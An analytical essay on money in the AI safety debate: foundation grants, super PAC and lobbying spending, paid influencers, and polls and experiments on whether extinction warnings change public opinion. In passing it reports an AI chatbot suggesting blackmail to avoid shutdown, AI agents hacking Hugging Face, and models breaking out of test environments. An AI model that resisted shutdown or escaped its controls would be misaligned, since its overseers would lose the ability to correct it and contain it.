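The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that the foundation had committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The foundation expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

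If Weiss-Blatt's total includes $1 billion for 2026, leaving that year out lowers it to about $1.88 billion. This is only a rough guide to the money already spent, because it excludes grants already received this year and includes earlier grants with instalments still to come. Large grants can take years to pay out. Epoch AI, for example, is due to get $68 million over three years.

Weiss-Blatt's estimate for a smaller donor, Macroscopic Ventures, is $112.4 million. The nonprofit gave around $30 million in 2025, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's page on it. At that rate, it would take almost four years to give $112.4 million.

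The purpose of the money matters even more than its timing. Coefficient Giving describes four large recent grants: $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation working on alignment; more than $70 million for Redwood Research; the $68 million for Epoch AI; and $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on safety. These grants, which total over $308 million, pay mainly for research rather than public persuasion.

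Published figures for spending on public communication are much smaller than Weiss-Blatt's total. The Future of Life Institute plans to spend $100,000 a month on a digital media programme. That is $1.2 million a year, or about 0.04 percent of that total.

| What one counts | Amount |
|---|---|
| Weiss-Blatt's total plus the money she left out | $3.75 billion |
| Weiss-Blatt's total | $2.88 billion |
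| The same total without 2026, if it includes $1 billion for that year | $1.88 billion |
| Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and 2025 | $519 million |
| A year of the Future of Life Institute's digital media programme, as planned | $1.2 million |

The last row underestimates donors' total spending on persuasion, since other groups run campaigns too. Research can also shape public debate without an advertising budget. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that OpenAI turned to Redwood Research for help after AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July. Coefficient Giving helped start Redwood and still funds it. When reporters want an independent expert on such an incident, they are likely to find one whose salary comes from a foundation that worries about AI. This gives the foundation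 real influence, but that influence depends on Redwood doing good work.

Some opponents of the safety movement cite a much larger figure. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article about a report from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. According to the Post, a network of donors around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. The Post put the amount given to candidates, dark-money groups and AI safety organisations at over $611 million, roughly a tenth of the $5.9 billion.

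Pixel Envy called the Post's presentation deceptive, and the foundation's accounts give a reason to agree. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says it directed over $1 billion that year to all its causes, which include global health and farm animal welfare. The $351 million for technical AI safety and related work was therefore at most about a third of its giving. Counting all these donors' giving as spending on AI doom would wrongly include money for unrelated work, such as providing malaria nets.

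### Sacks's charge and the funders' reply

In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires, according to the Fortune article *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He drew on the work of Weiss-Blatt, who at the time put the donors' spending at more than $1 billion. Sacks's evidence was a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, a difference he attributed to "propaganda money".

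Open Philanthropy, as the foundation was still called, replied that technology and scientific progress had drastically improved people's lives, which was why it funded so much work on them. It said leaders of both parties shared its view that AI could do enormous good but also posed unprecedented risks, and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage those risks. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the foundation hates technology, but it is less helpful on whether the foundation's money has changed public opinion.

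Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, had a better reply to the claim that donors had bought public opinion. He told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, whereas the billionaires talk about extinction. If the donors had bought public opinion, one would expect the public to fear extinction, since that is the risk they paid to warn about. Adelstein also thought the movement was more fragmented than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggested, while Weiss-Blatt called it "top down". They could both be right, since hundreds of groups can rely on a few donors and still disagree with one another.

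The comparison between China and America is weak evidence because the two countries have different governments, newspapers and job markets, any of which could affect how people feel about AI. Sacks would have a stronger case if opinion of AI had worsened in America soon after the donors began paying for publicity, but not in similar countries where they spent little.

Receiving a grant also doesn't prove that someone is insincere. Suppose a foundation gets 100 applications, 50 of them from people who already fear superintelligence, and it funds those 50. Every grantee agrees with the foundation, but the money hasn't changed anyone's mind. It lets 50 people work full time on something they might otherwise have discussed in the evenings, so they will write more papers and answer more calls from reporters than equally sincere people who have other jobs.

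Some funders have financial stakes in AI themselves. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, and Macroscopic Ventures also invested, so they could profit from the technology they warn about. Sacks comes from venture capital, which has a great deal to lose from strict rules, and he has since launched his own AI super PAC.

### Sponsored videos and funded reporters

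For about a decade, wealthy donors mostly tried to persuade universities, governments and AI companies to take the risk of extinction seriously. Some safety groups have recently started paying to reach a mass audience. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes how they recruit YouTube and TikTok creators. The Post disclosed that it has a content partnership with OpenAI.

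ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drew just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration with another channel drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

This shows how much attention money can buy, though the creators had already built the audience. Many *SciShow* viewers would have watched that week's episode whatever it was about. The sponsorship also didn't commit Green to ControlAI's opinion. He told the Post that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", and that he wants viewers to hear a variety of views. ControlAI paid to set the agenda by putting its subject in a video with 1.8 million views, and that could succeed even if most of the viewers ended up agreeing with Green.

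The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects since it launched its media programme in 2025. The Frame Fellowship, based in Berkeley, supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required that 60 percent of the content they made in that time be about AI's impact on society. Fellows could meet this requirement with subjects other than extinction. Janet Oganah, a fellow whose followers are mostly women, posts mainly about work and jobs.

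A video's title can matter more than its sponsor. Donors can pay for more videos, but audiences create the incentive to choose the most frightening word. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Hardly anyone watched until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", citing a detail in Anthropic's paper. The video then reached 10 million views, over five times as many as the *SciShow* episode.

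Paying for journalism raises harder questions than sponsoring videos, because readers expect reporters to be independent. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters' salaries for up to two years while they cover AI at established newsrooms. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* lists placements at NBC News, Bloomberg, TIME, The Guardian and several other outlets. It describes the arrangement as a pipeline for coverage that treats AI "as a slow-motion apocalypse".

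The price in the headline is weak evidence of slant, because any reporter's salary divided by a small enough number of articles gives a large cost per article, and investigative reporters write slowly. The Dossier is the newsletter of Jordan Schachtel, who also has a stake in the debate as a senior policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a political group that opposes the safety movement.

It is still reasonable to worry about a funder choosing the fellows, because it can influence coverage without touching an article, simply by preferring applicants who find catastrophic risk interesting. The usual protections are that the newsroom's editors assign and check the stories, and that the newsroom tells readers who pays the reporter. To test whether these work, someone could compare the fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same beat, using coders who don't know who wrote each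 article. If the fellows mentioned extinction no more often than their colleagues did, the Dossier's accusation would fail.

### Super PACs and lobbying

Election spending is much better documented. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate, but it must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* compiles these reports into a list that gives the committee, candidate, date and sum for each entry. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, but anyone can check the list against the official filings. Nonprofit advocacy groups can often keep their donors secret, and such spending is known as dark money.

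The largest network on the industry's side is Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. NOTUS also lists the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity as donors.

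Leading the Future's size, like Weiss-Blatt's total, depends on what one counts. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the network and its affiliates claimed to have raised more than $140 million. Months later, Citation Needed's tracker showed that the network's three super PACs had raised $75.8 million. The gap of at least $64 million may include unpaid pledges and money for affiliates such as Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, complained to the New York Post of a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism".

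Public First, the main network on the other side, wants stronger safeguards and, like its rival, has one super PAC for each party. Anthropic gave $20 million to the related nonprofit, Public First Action, in February 2026 and announced another $20 million in July (Reuters, *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*, 2026). The nonprofit also announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, 2026).

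Sledge (2026) noted in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic bars Public First Action from using the company's money on elections. This restricts the group less than it seems to, because Anthropic's money can pay for policy work and free other donations for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also given $1 million of his own money to the Public First network, and the company has set up a separate political committee funded by employees.

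Public First and its allies outspent the pro-industry groups on the elections themselves. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) used Transformer's tracker to put spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million up to 6 November. Groups that favour stronger rules spent $44.4 million of that, and pro-industry groups spent $27.9 million. Stan gives a total of $79 million from a different tracker.

| Kind of money | Groups that want stronger rules | Groups that want lighter rules |
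|---|---|---|
| Largest sums given to or announced by a political network | $40 million from Anthropic to Public First Action | Over $140 million announced by Leading the Future and its affiliates |
| Super PAC spending to 6 November 2026 | $44.4 million | $27.9 million |
| Spending for or against one candidate, Alex Bores | About $15 million for | Over $8.1 million against |

Only part of the $44.4 million can fairly be called "doomer" money. Some of the total came from Guardrails Alliance, whose donors include teachers' unions and technology workers, and from Tomorrow Together, which a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps to lead. Gage classes both groups as populists who object mainly to who controls AI. In June, Fortune (2026) used Transformer's broad categories and put the safety side ahead by nearly $28 million to $22 million. At almost the same date, *The AI Industry's Bid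 to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous tracker, put Leading the Future ahead by $26.3 million to $18.9 million. The tracker counted only Public First on the safety side, which probably explains much of the difference. It also recorded $1.9 million from Meta.

People at the same company have also funded opposing sides. OpenAI's Brockman helps to fund Leading the Future, but some OpenAI and Anthropic employees gave money to Dream NYC, a group that supported Bores against Leading the Future's attacks.

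Molly White, who runs the tracker that Stan used, relies on subscriptions to her newsletter and distrusts both networks. In *I’m launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*, she argued that OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors trying to steer regulation in their own favor. She suspects that the rules Anthropic supports would often hurt its rivals more than they would protect the public. Critics often charge that alarm about AI helps AI companies, and Anthropic's $40 million makes that charge harder to dismiss. But a company that sincerely wanted strict rules would also pay to promote them, so the donation is consistent with either motive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a critic of the companies, told the Post that safety advocates do not raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he worried that many advocates are too close to the companies to propose anything that would really hurt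 them.

White also points out that advertisements from these super PACs often don't mention AI. In 2024 a cryptocurrency super PAC spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, but its advertisements were about manufacturing jobs and immigration. Such spending may decide who writes laws on AI without affecting what the public thinks of AI. As an attempt to frame the debate, it is hardly comparable to ControlAI's spending on videos about superintelligence.

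Companies also lobby officials directly, and in the United States they have to report how much they spend on it. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, put the two companies' combined federal lobbying at a record $3.17 million in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic alone spent more than the chipmaker Nvidia. Anthropic's July gift to Public First Action was more than six times that combined total, so lobbying reports leave out most of its political spending. The total also doesn't show how much was spent on lobbying about catastrophic risk rather than government contracts or chip exports.

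Spending plans deserve more caution than filings. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported that Innovation Council Action, which Sacks endorsed, intended to spend over $100 million on Republicans in the midterms. That is more than the combined spending of all the AI-focused super PACs in Gage's count. But it is planned spending, like the projected commitments in Weiss-Blatt's total, and a fair comparison would leave out both.

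### Influencers and the backlash against safety advocates

Safety groups pay people with large followings, and so do others. Philip Dowdell's November 2026 investigation for Model Republic, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, found that over 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Few of them disclosed it. Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against AI companies' conduct, so it has as clear an interest in this story as The Dossier has in Tarbell.

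Its evidence is much better than The Dossier's, though, because readers can follow each step. An influencer posts a shortened link, which passes almost instantly through the address mycreator.studio and then opens the article. Mycreator.studio records a code for the influencer and the campaign. In 2022, WIRED reported on another web address used by Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers, and links from that address also passed through mycreator.studio. Many of the links also open pages whose addresses include "urban_legend" as the source of the visit. Urban Legend's 2023 terms promised creators a fee for results, such as clicks or sign-ups.

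Dowdell found over 8,000 posts with such links. Most had nothing to do with AI, but at least two dozen campaigns did. Their most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI are "woke" and that the United States should sell Nvidia's chips to China. Only three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI. Some of the articles also seem to have been paid for, since Trending Politics, a conservative site, labelled four of its five promoted pieces as sponsored.

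The links are strong evidence that Urban Legend tracked the posts, fairly strong evidence that it paid for them, and much weaker evidence of who paid Urban Legend. One post was labelled an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by Schachtel, which connects them to Innovation Council Action but does not prove that the group paid. Nvidia did not necessarily buy the posts that help it, since other people also want it to sell chips to China. Many of the posts attacked OpenAI, whose president helps to fund Build American AI's network, which would be odd if the same industry had paid for everything.

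Johnston (2026) had noticed a similar pattern in January, in Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*. More than a dozen conservative influencers had posted suspiciously similar criticism of the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced chips from China. Similar wording is weaker evidence of payment than a tracking link, because people who share a cause often copy one another without being paid.

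In September, Johnston examined the backlash that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts attacking safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". All nine had circulated for a long time but rose sharply right after Coxon's thread. He identified Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz and the White House among the accounts driving much of the backlash.

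A paid campaign would produce a sudden rise, but one would also expect it when a thread with over 170 million views makes a claim that many readers find ridiculous. Johnston acknowledged that some of the busiest critics had no known ties to the industry, and that a few were on the left and dismissed safety fears as hype. He also started by looking for accounts that promoted the attacks, so his sample can show that industry figures took part but not what share of the criticism came from them, which a random sample of posts about Coxon would show.

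Johnston argued that the accusation of a concerted messaging campaign fits the accusers as well as their targets. This seems right. Coefficient Giving's money no more makes every worried researcher a shill than the industry's money makes every critic of AI safety one, but each side's funding is a reason to check that side's claims against sources it did not pay for.

### What the election money bought

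Before the midterm elections of November 2026, the networks concentrated on the primaries, where Sledge counted $50.7 million in spending. They spent $21.3 million of this on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a state law on AI safety. Bores lost to Micah Lasher despite heavy support from Public First. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear victory for Leading the Future.

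Leading the Future then entered three competitive races in the general election and lost all of them. In South Carolina, it backed Darline Graham for the Senate, and she lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." Press reports put the spending on Graham at $4.8 million, while Gage found $3.2 million in the federal records. The network finished with more than $20 million unspent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

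The Democrats Public First backed won, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. All ten candidates the populist groups opposed in the general election lost. But most of those ten were Republicans, and Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House, so many of the ten would probably have lost anyway. A candidate's party seems to explain these results better than who paid for the advertisements.

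Win rates can also overstate a donor's influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examined the cryptocurrency industry's claim to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. The industry's main network had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Anyone with enough money can build a high win rate by donating to candidates who are already likely to win. The industry also spent $64 million in 2026 to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won.

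The money may still have had an effect. Leading the Future might have lost by more without it, and a politician who has seen $8 million spent against Bores may quietly drop a bill on AI. White thinks much of the crypto industry's power in Congress comes from fear of such spending. Election results can't show whether legislators were deterred, but comparing how they voted on AI before and after a super PAC attacked one of their colleagues might.

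Spending can also have unintended effects. Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, told the Post that the money going into the opposing camps has polarised the field. In Hickok's view, policymakers now treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist, at a time when they need to give more attention to AI's effects on civil rights. According to Gage, AI ethics groups had no super PAC money in the midterms.

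## Experiments and polls: what extinction warnings do to public opinion

Donors can pay to put a warning about AI in front of millions of people, but spending records don't show whether it changed anyone's mind. Experiments and repeated polls suggest that warnings of extinction make people somewhat more worried about it, but that hardly anyone treats AI as one of the most pressing problems.

### Testing the distraction argument on readers

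In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about the harm AI already does. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In all, 10,800 people took part, each only once.

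Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants at random into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

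| What people rated | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | February | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
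| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data. If all 69 were false, three or four would still pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance.

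The extinction headlines made readers think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Their average rating rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, as if 28 in every 100 readers had moved up one point and the rest hadn't moved. That is a modest change, but they read only five headlines. On a ten-point version of the question, the rise was 0.31, which could easily be due to chance after the adjustment.

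The fall of 0.42 in May, when people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, best fits the distraction argument and only just missed the threshold. But the June experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one picked at random, found a small rise. The published figures imply that the true change in June was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, a range that excludes a fall as large as May's. Half of the people in May were British and everyone in June was American, so Britons may react differently. A larger British experiment could settle this.

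Hoes worded the finding more carefully in the University of Zurich's announcement than in the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. She also had little reason to want a result that pleases people who fear extinction, since she called their worry "sci-fi doom" on social media. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, objected to that phrase but welcomed the finding. The post's title slightly overstates the evidence. Extinction headlines clearly raised concern about immediate harm in February, but the rise in June was smaller and could have been due to chance.

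The experiments are evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They don't show whether legislators, editors or foundations neglect those harms because of extinction warnings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as if it were human, also separates the effects on readers from the effects on institutions, and leaves open how the warnings affect funding and regulation. Researchers could test this by briefing a random selection of legislators' staff on extinction and recording what their offices worked on over the following months.

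Another difficulty is that the control group read nothing. To measure what readers lose when a story about extinction displaces one about biased software, researchers would need to compare people who read the extinction headlines with people who read about immediate harm. Hoes and Gilardi have published the data needed for this comparison.

### Willingness to act

Because people can worry about something without acting on it, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, measured whether reading about different harms from AI made people willing to act. In a preregistered trial in March 2026, it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about particular harms, then ranked the harms on an index of willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

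The organisation's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a design in which different groups would read about different harms. Researchers would record both what people said they intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign. The most effective harm scores exactly 100 on the index, which suggests that the other scores are relative to it, so 14 does not mean that 14 percent of readers would act.

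A relative index can make small differences look large. Suppose, with invented figures, that 23 percent of people sign a petition after reading nothing, 24 percent after reading about extinction and 30 percent after reading about environmental harm. The gains are 1 point and 7 points, so an index that sets the larger gain at 100 puts the smaller one at 14, although the two groups differ by only 6 signatures per hundred people. The real gap may have been much wider, but checking that would require the signing rate for each group.

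Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is useful evidence because people often don't do what they say they will, and signing is an action. But that rate combines people who read about different harms, so it doesn't show that those who read about extinction signed less often. If the trial kept the eight groups in the proposal, each had about 430 people, and a difference of less than about 6 percentage points between two groups could be due to chance.

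The petition may also have suited some harms better than others. It is easy to see what a regulator could do about a data centre's use of water. But someone newly frightened of superintelligence might see little use in a petition for regulation, either because they want a worldwide ban or because they think the situation is hopeless.

### Psychological barriers to the message

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Philip Trippenbach, Isabella Scala and colleagues proposed three reasons why people resist warnings of extinction. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants the public to demand stronger rules on AI.

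- **Avoiding thoughts of death.** Psychologists who work on terror management theory argue that people reminded of their own death become defensive, cling to what they already believe and dismiss the reminder. On this view, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* catches the eye and then puts people off.
- **Underestimating exponential growth.** Something that doubles every month is 4,096 times as large after a year, but most people guess far too low. A scenario like *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, may therefore seem unrealistic.
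- **Lacking a personal connection.** People remember and respond to information better when they can relate it to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. A parent can easily imagine a teenager confiding in a chatbot.

Trippenbach and colleagues then tested messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they might call everything important. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

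The test shows that the extinction messages were unpopular, but it doesn't show that the three barriers were the reason. People who had considered the argument and found it weak would also choose those messages as the least compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues think the danger is real, so they look for a psychological reason why people don't respond to it. A critic such as Pinker would say that people have judged the danger correctly.

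They also discuss a case that fits their theory badly, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which depicted nuclear war and moved both the public and politicians. They answer that nuclear war did not seem abstract to viewers, who knew about Hiroshima and in many cases remembered the Second World War. That helps to explain why viewers felt a personal connection to the film, but not why the thought of dying didn't put them off. If a film about nuclear war overcame the fear of death, that fear can't be much of a barrier. Coxon's thread also spread widely despite telling people that they might die, though the theory allows for a bold warning to attract attention before people dismiss it.

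Extinction came last in both Social Change Lab's trial and this test, but the most effective theme differed. Messages about jobs did best in America, where environmental harm was not one of the themes, but scored only 58 in Britain. Messages about relationships did poorly in Britain, while those about children did well in America. Campaigners should therefore be wary of treating either ranking as a general rule.

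People may support AI regulation without being persuaded that AI could cause extinction. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that respondents backed six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The policies included government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

### Where extinction ranks among worries

Early in 2026, YouGov polled Americans on their concerns about technology in general. *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 84 percent were concerned about misinformation, 83 percent about privacy and 79 percent about children's development, but only 41 percent were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe, regardless of what they had just read.

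In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty percent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. Respondents ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that many people see AI as part of a wider set of changes that make life less secure, which would help explain why poorer respondents worried about it more.

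GZERO Media (2026) described a poll by the research firm Public First in which people in rich and poor countries put AI ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between powers. This suggests that AI can rank alongside familiar political issues when pollsters include it in the list, though it doesn't show which dangers people had in mind.

In a survey of 2,140 American adults, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC carried out the survey from 24 to 28 September, about two weeks after Coxon resigned. About 8 in 10 respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence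 is developing too fast*).

People can want AI under human control without fearing extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. In the same poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so if extinction warnings work as advertising for those leaders, they have not won them the public's trust.

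### A reported fall that doesn't match

One argument for dropping the extinction message is that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, figures attributed to the Seismic Foundation. The comparison looks unreliable. *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) presents the foundation's 2025 survey as the first to reveal these attitudes, and the foundation did the fieldwork in a single month. The 67 percent figure would have to come from another survey, which may have used a different question or covered different countries.

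The foundation's own staff also give a different account. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that concern about loss of control was holding steady at around 60 percent, and cited the foundation's report among their sources. Someone could get 36 percent from the same report by counting only the most worried people, or by using a question about a more specific danger. We can't tell whether the change from 67 to 36 percent is a fall in concern without comparing the wording of the two questions.

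### One question since 2023

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. Their answers are the best available evidence on whether years of warnings have changed opinion.

| When | Very or somewhat concerned | People surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 |
| November 2023 | 43% | 1,989 |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 |

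The April figure comes from YouGov's poll shortly after the pause letter. The statement on extinction followed in May, but by November YouGov (2023) found slightly less concern than before. The figure for late 2024, reported in MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*, is lower by more than chance would explain. The prominent warnings of 2023 therefore had no lasting effect large enough to show up in the national figures, unless concern would have fallen further without them.

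YouGov found that concern rose again after March 2025. *AI 2027* came out that April, but it is unlikely to have caused much of the rise directly. One percentage point of American adults is more than 2.5 million people, and fewer than a million people worldwide visited the scenario's website in its first weeks. Podcasts and news stories about the scenario could have reached many more people, and ordinary experience of better chatbots could also have raised concern.

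YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups lived through the same three years of books, films and resignations, so if the warnings had persuaded people mainly by argument, it would be odd for them to persuade only liberals. Liberals may have become more suspicious of AI companies as President Trump sided with the industry against regulation, and then found predictions of disaster easier to believe. The figures can't confirm this, but they suggest that politics affects how people respond to such warnings.

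### Before and after Coxon's thread

A poll measuring the effect of the September warnings would ideally ask the same question shortly before and shortly after 8 September 2026. Quinnipiac comes closest, having asked Americans in March and again in September whether AI would do more good or more harm in their daily lives. In September, 53 percent said more harm and 34 percent said more good, which Quinnipiac called little changed. It had already reported in March that views of AI were souring. This part of public opinion had therefore soured before Coxon's thread and changed little after it.

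But a warning of extinction doesn't necessarily affect what people expect from AI in their daily lives. Quinnipiac's September poll also found that 73 percent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That would be a better measure, but there is no March figure to compare it with.

Other polls suggest that opinion did move. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after a week of warnings, and its *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from 18 to 21 September. In the American poll, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The warnings could explain the rise in concern, but so could a trend that had begun months earlier, especially since AI models had broken out of test environments that summer.

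The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports the answers of about 1,300 Americans to the same core questions on AI in February and March and again in June and July. Asking them again after September may provide a better test, because the centre could compare any change across September with the change between spring and summer. If the two changes were about the same size, the September warnings probably added little.

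CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (mid-September 2026) mainly found that even alarmed respondents mostly wanted AI companies to slow down, not stop. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Most people therefore want something closer to Amodei's proposal than to the ban Yudkowsky and Soares seek.

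### A prompted question and an unprompted one

In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46 percent said they were very or somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) instead asked people in Britain to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any. Only 9 percent mentioned AI, compared with 58 percent who mentioned climate change, 42 percent nuclear and similar weapons, and 37 percent pandemics.

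YouGov named AI as a possible cause of extinction and asked people how concerned they were, while Rethink Priorities counted only people who thought of AI themselves. The prompt can't explain the whole gap, because the polls also differ in country and year, and a person can be concerned about something without thinking it likely. Even when prompted, more Americans worried about at least four other possible causes of extinction than about AI. Mentioning AI may raise the number of people who say they are worried without making it rank higher among their worries.

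"Concerned" is also ambiguous. A commenter on the forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* pointed out that respondents could take YouGov's question to be about how worried they are, given how likely they think extinction is, or about how bad they think extinction would be. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent could reasonably answer "very concerned".

Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a collection of surveys up to 2025, shows how much the results depend on the question. On average, 28 percent agreed when asked whether AI might cause extinction, 49 percent said they were concerned about extinction or catastrophe, and 62 percent were concerned about superintelligence or losing control. Campaigners and sceptics can therefore both quote genuine polls that suit their case. The averages are only a rough guide, because the questions came from different countries.

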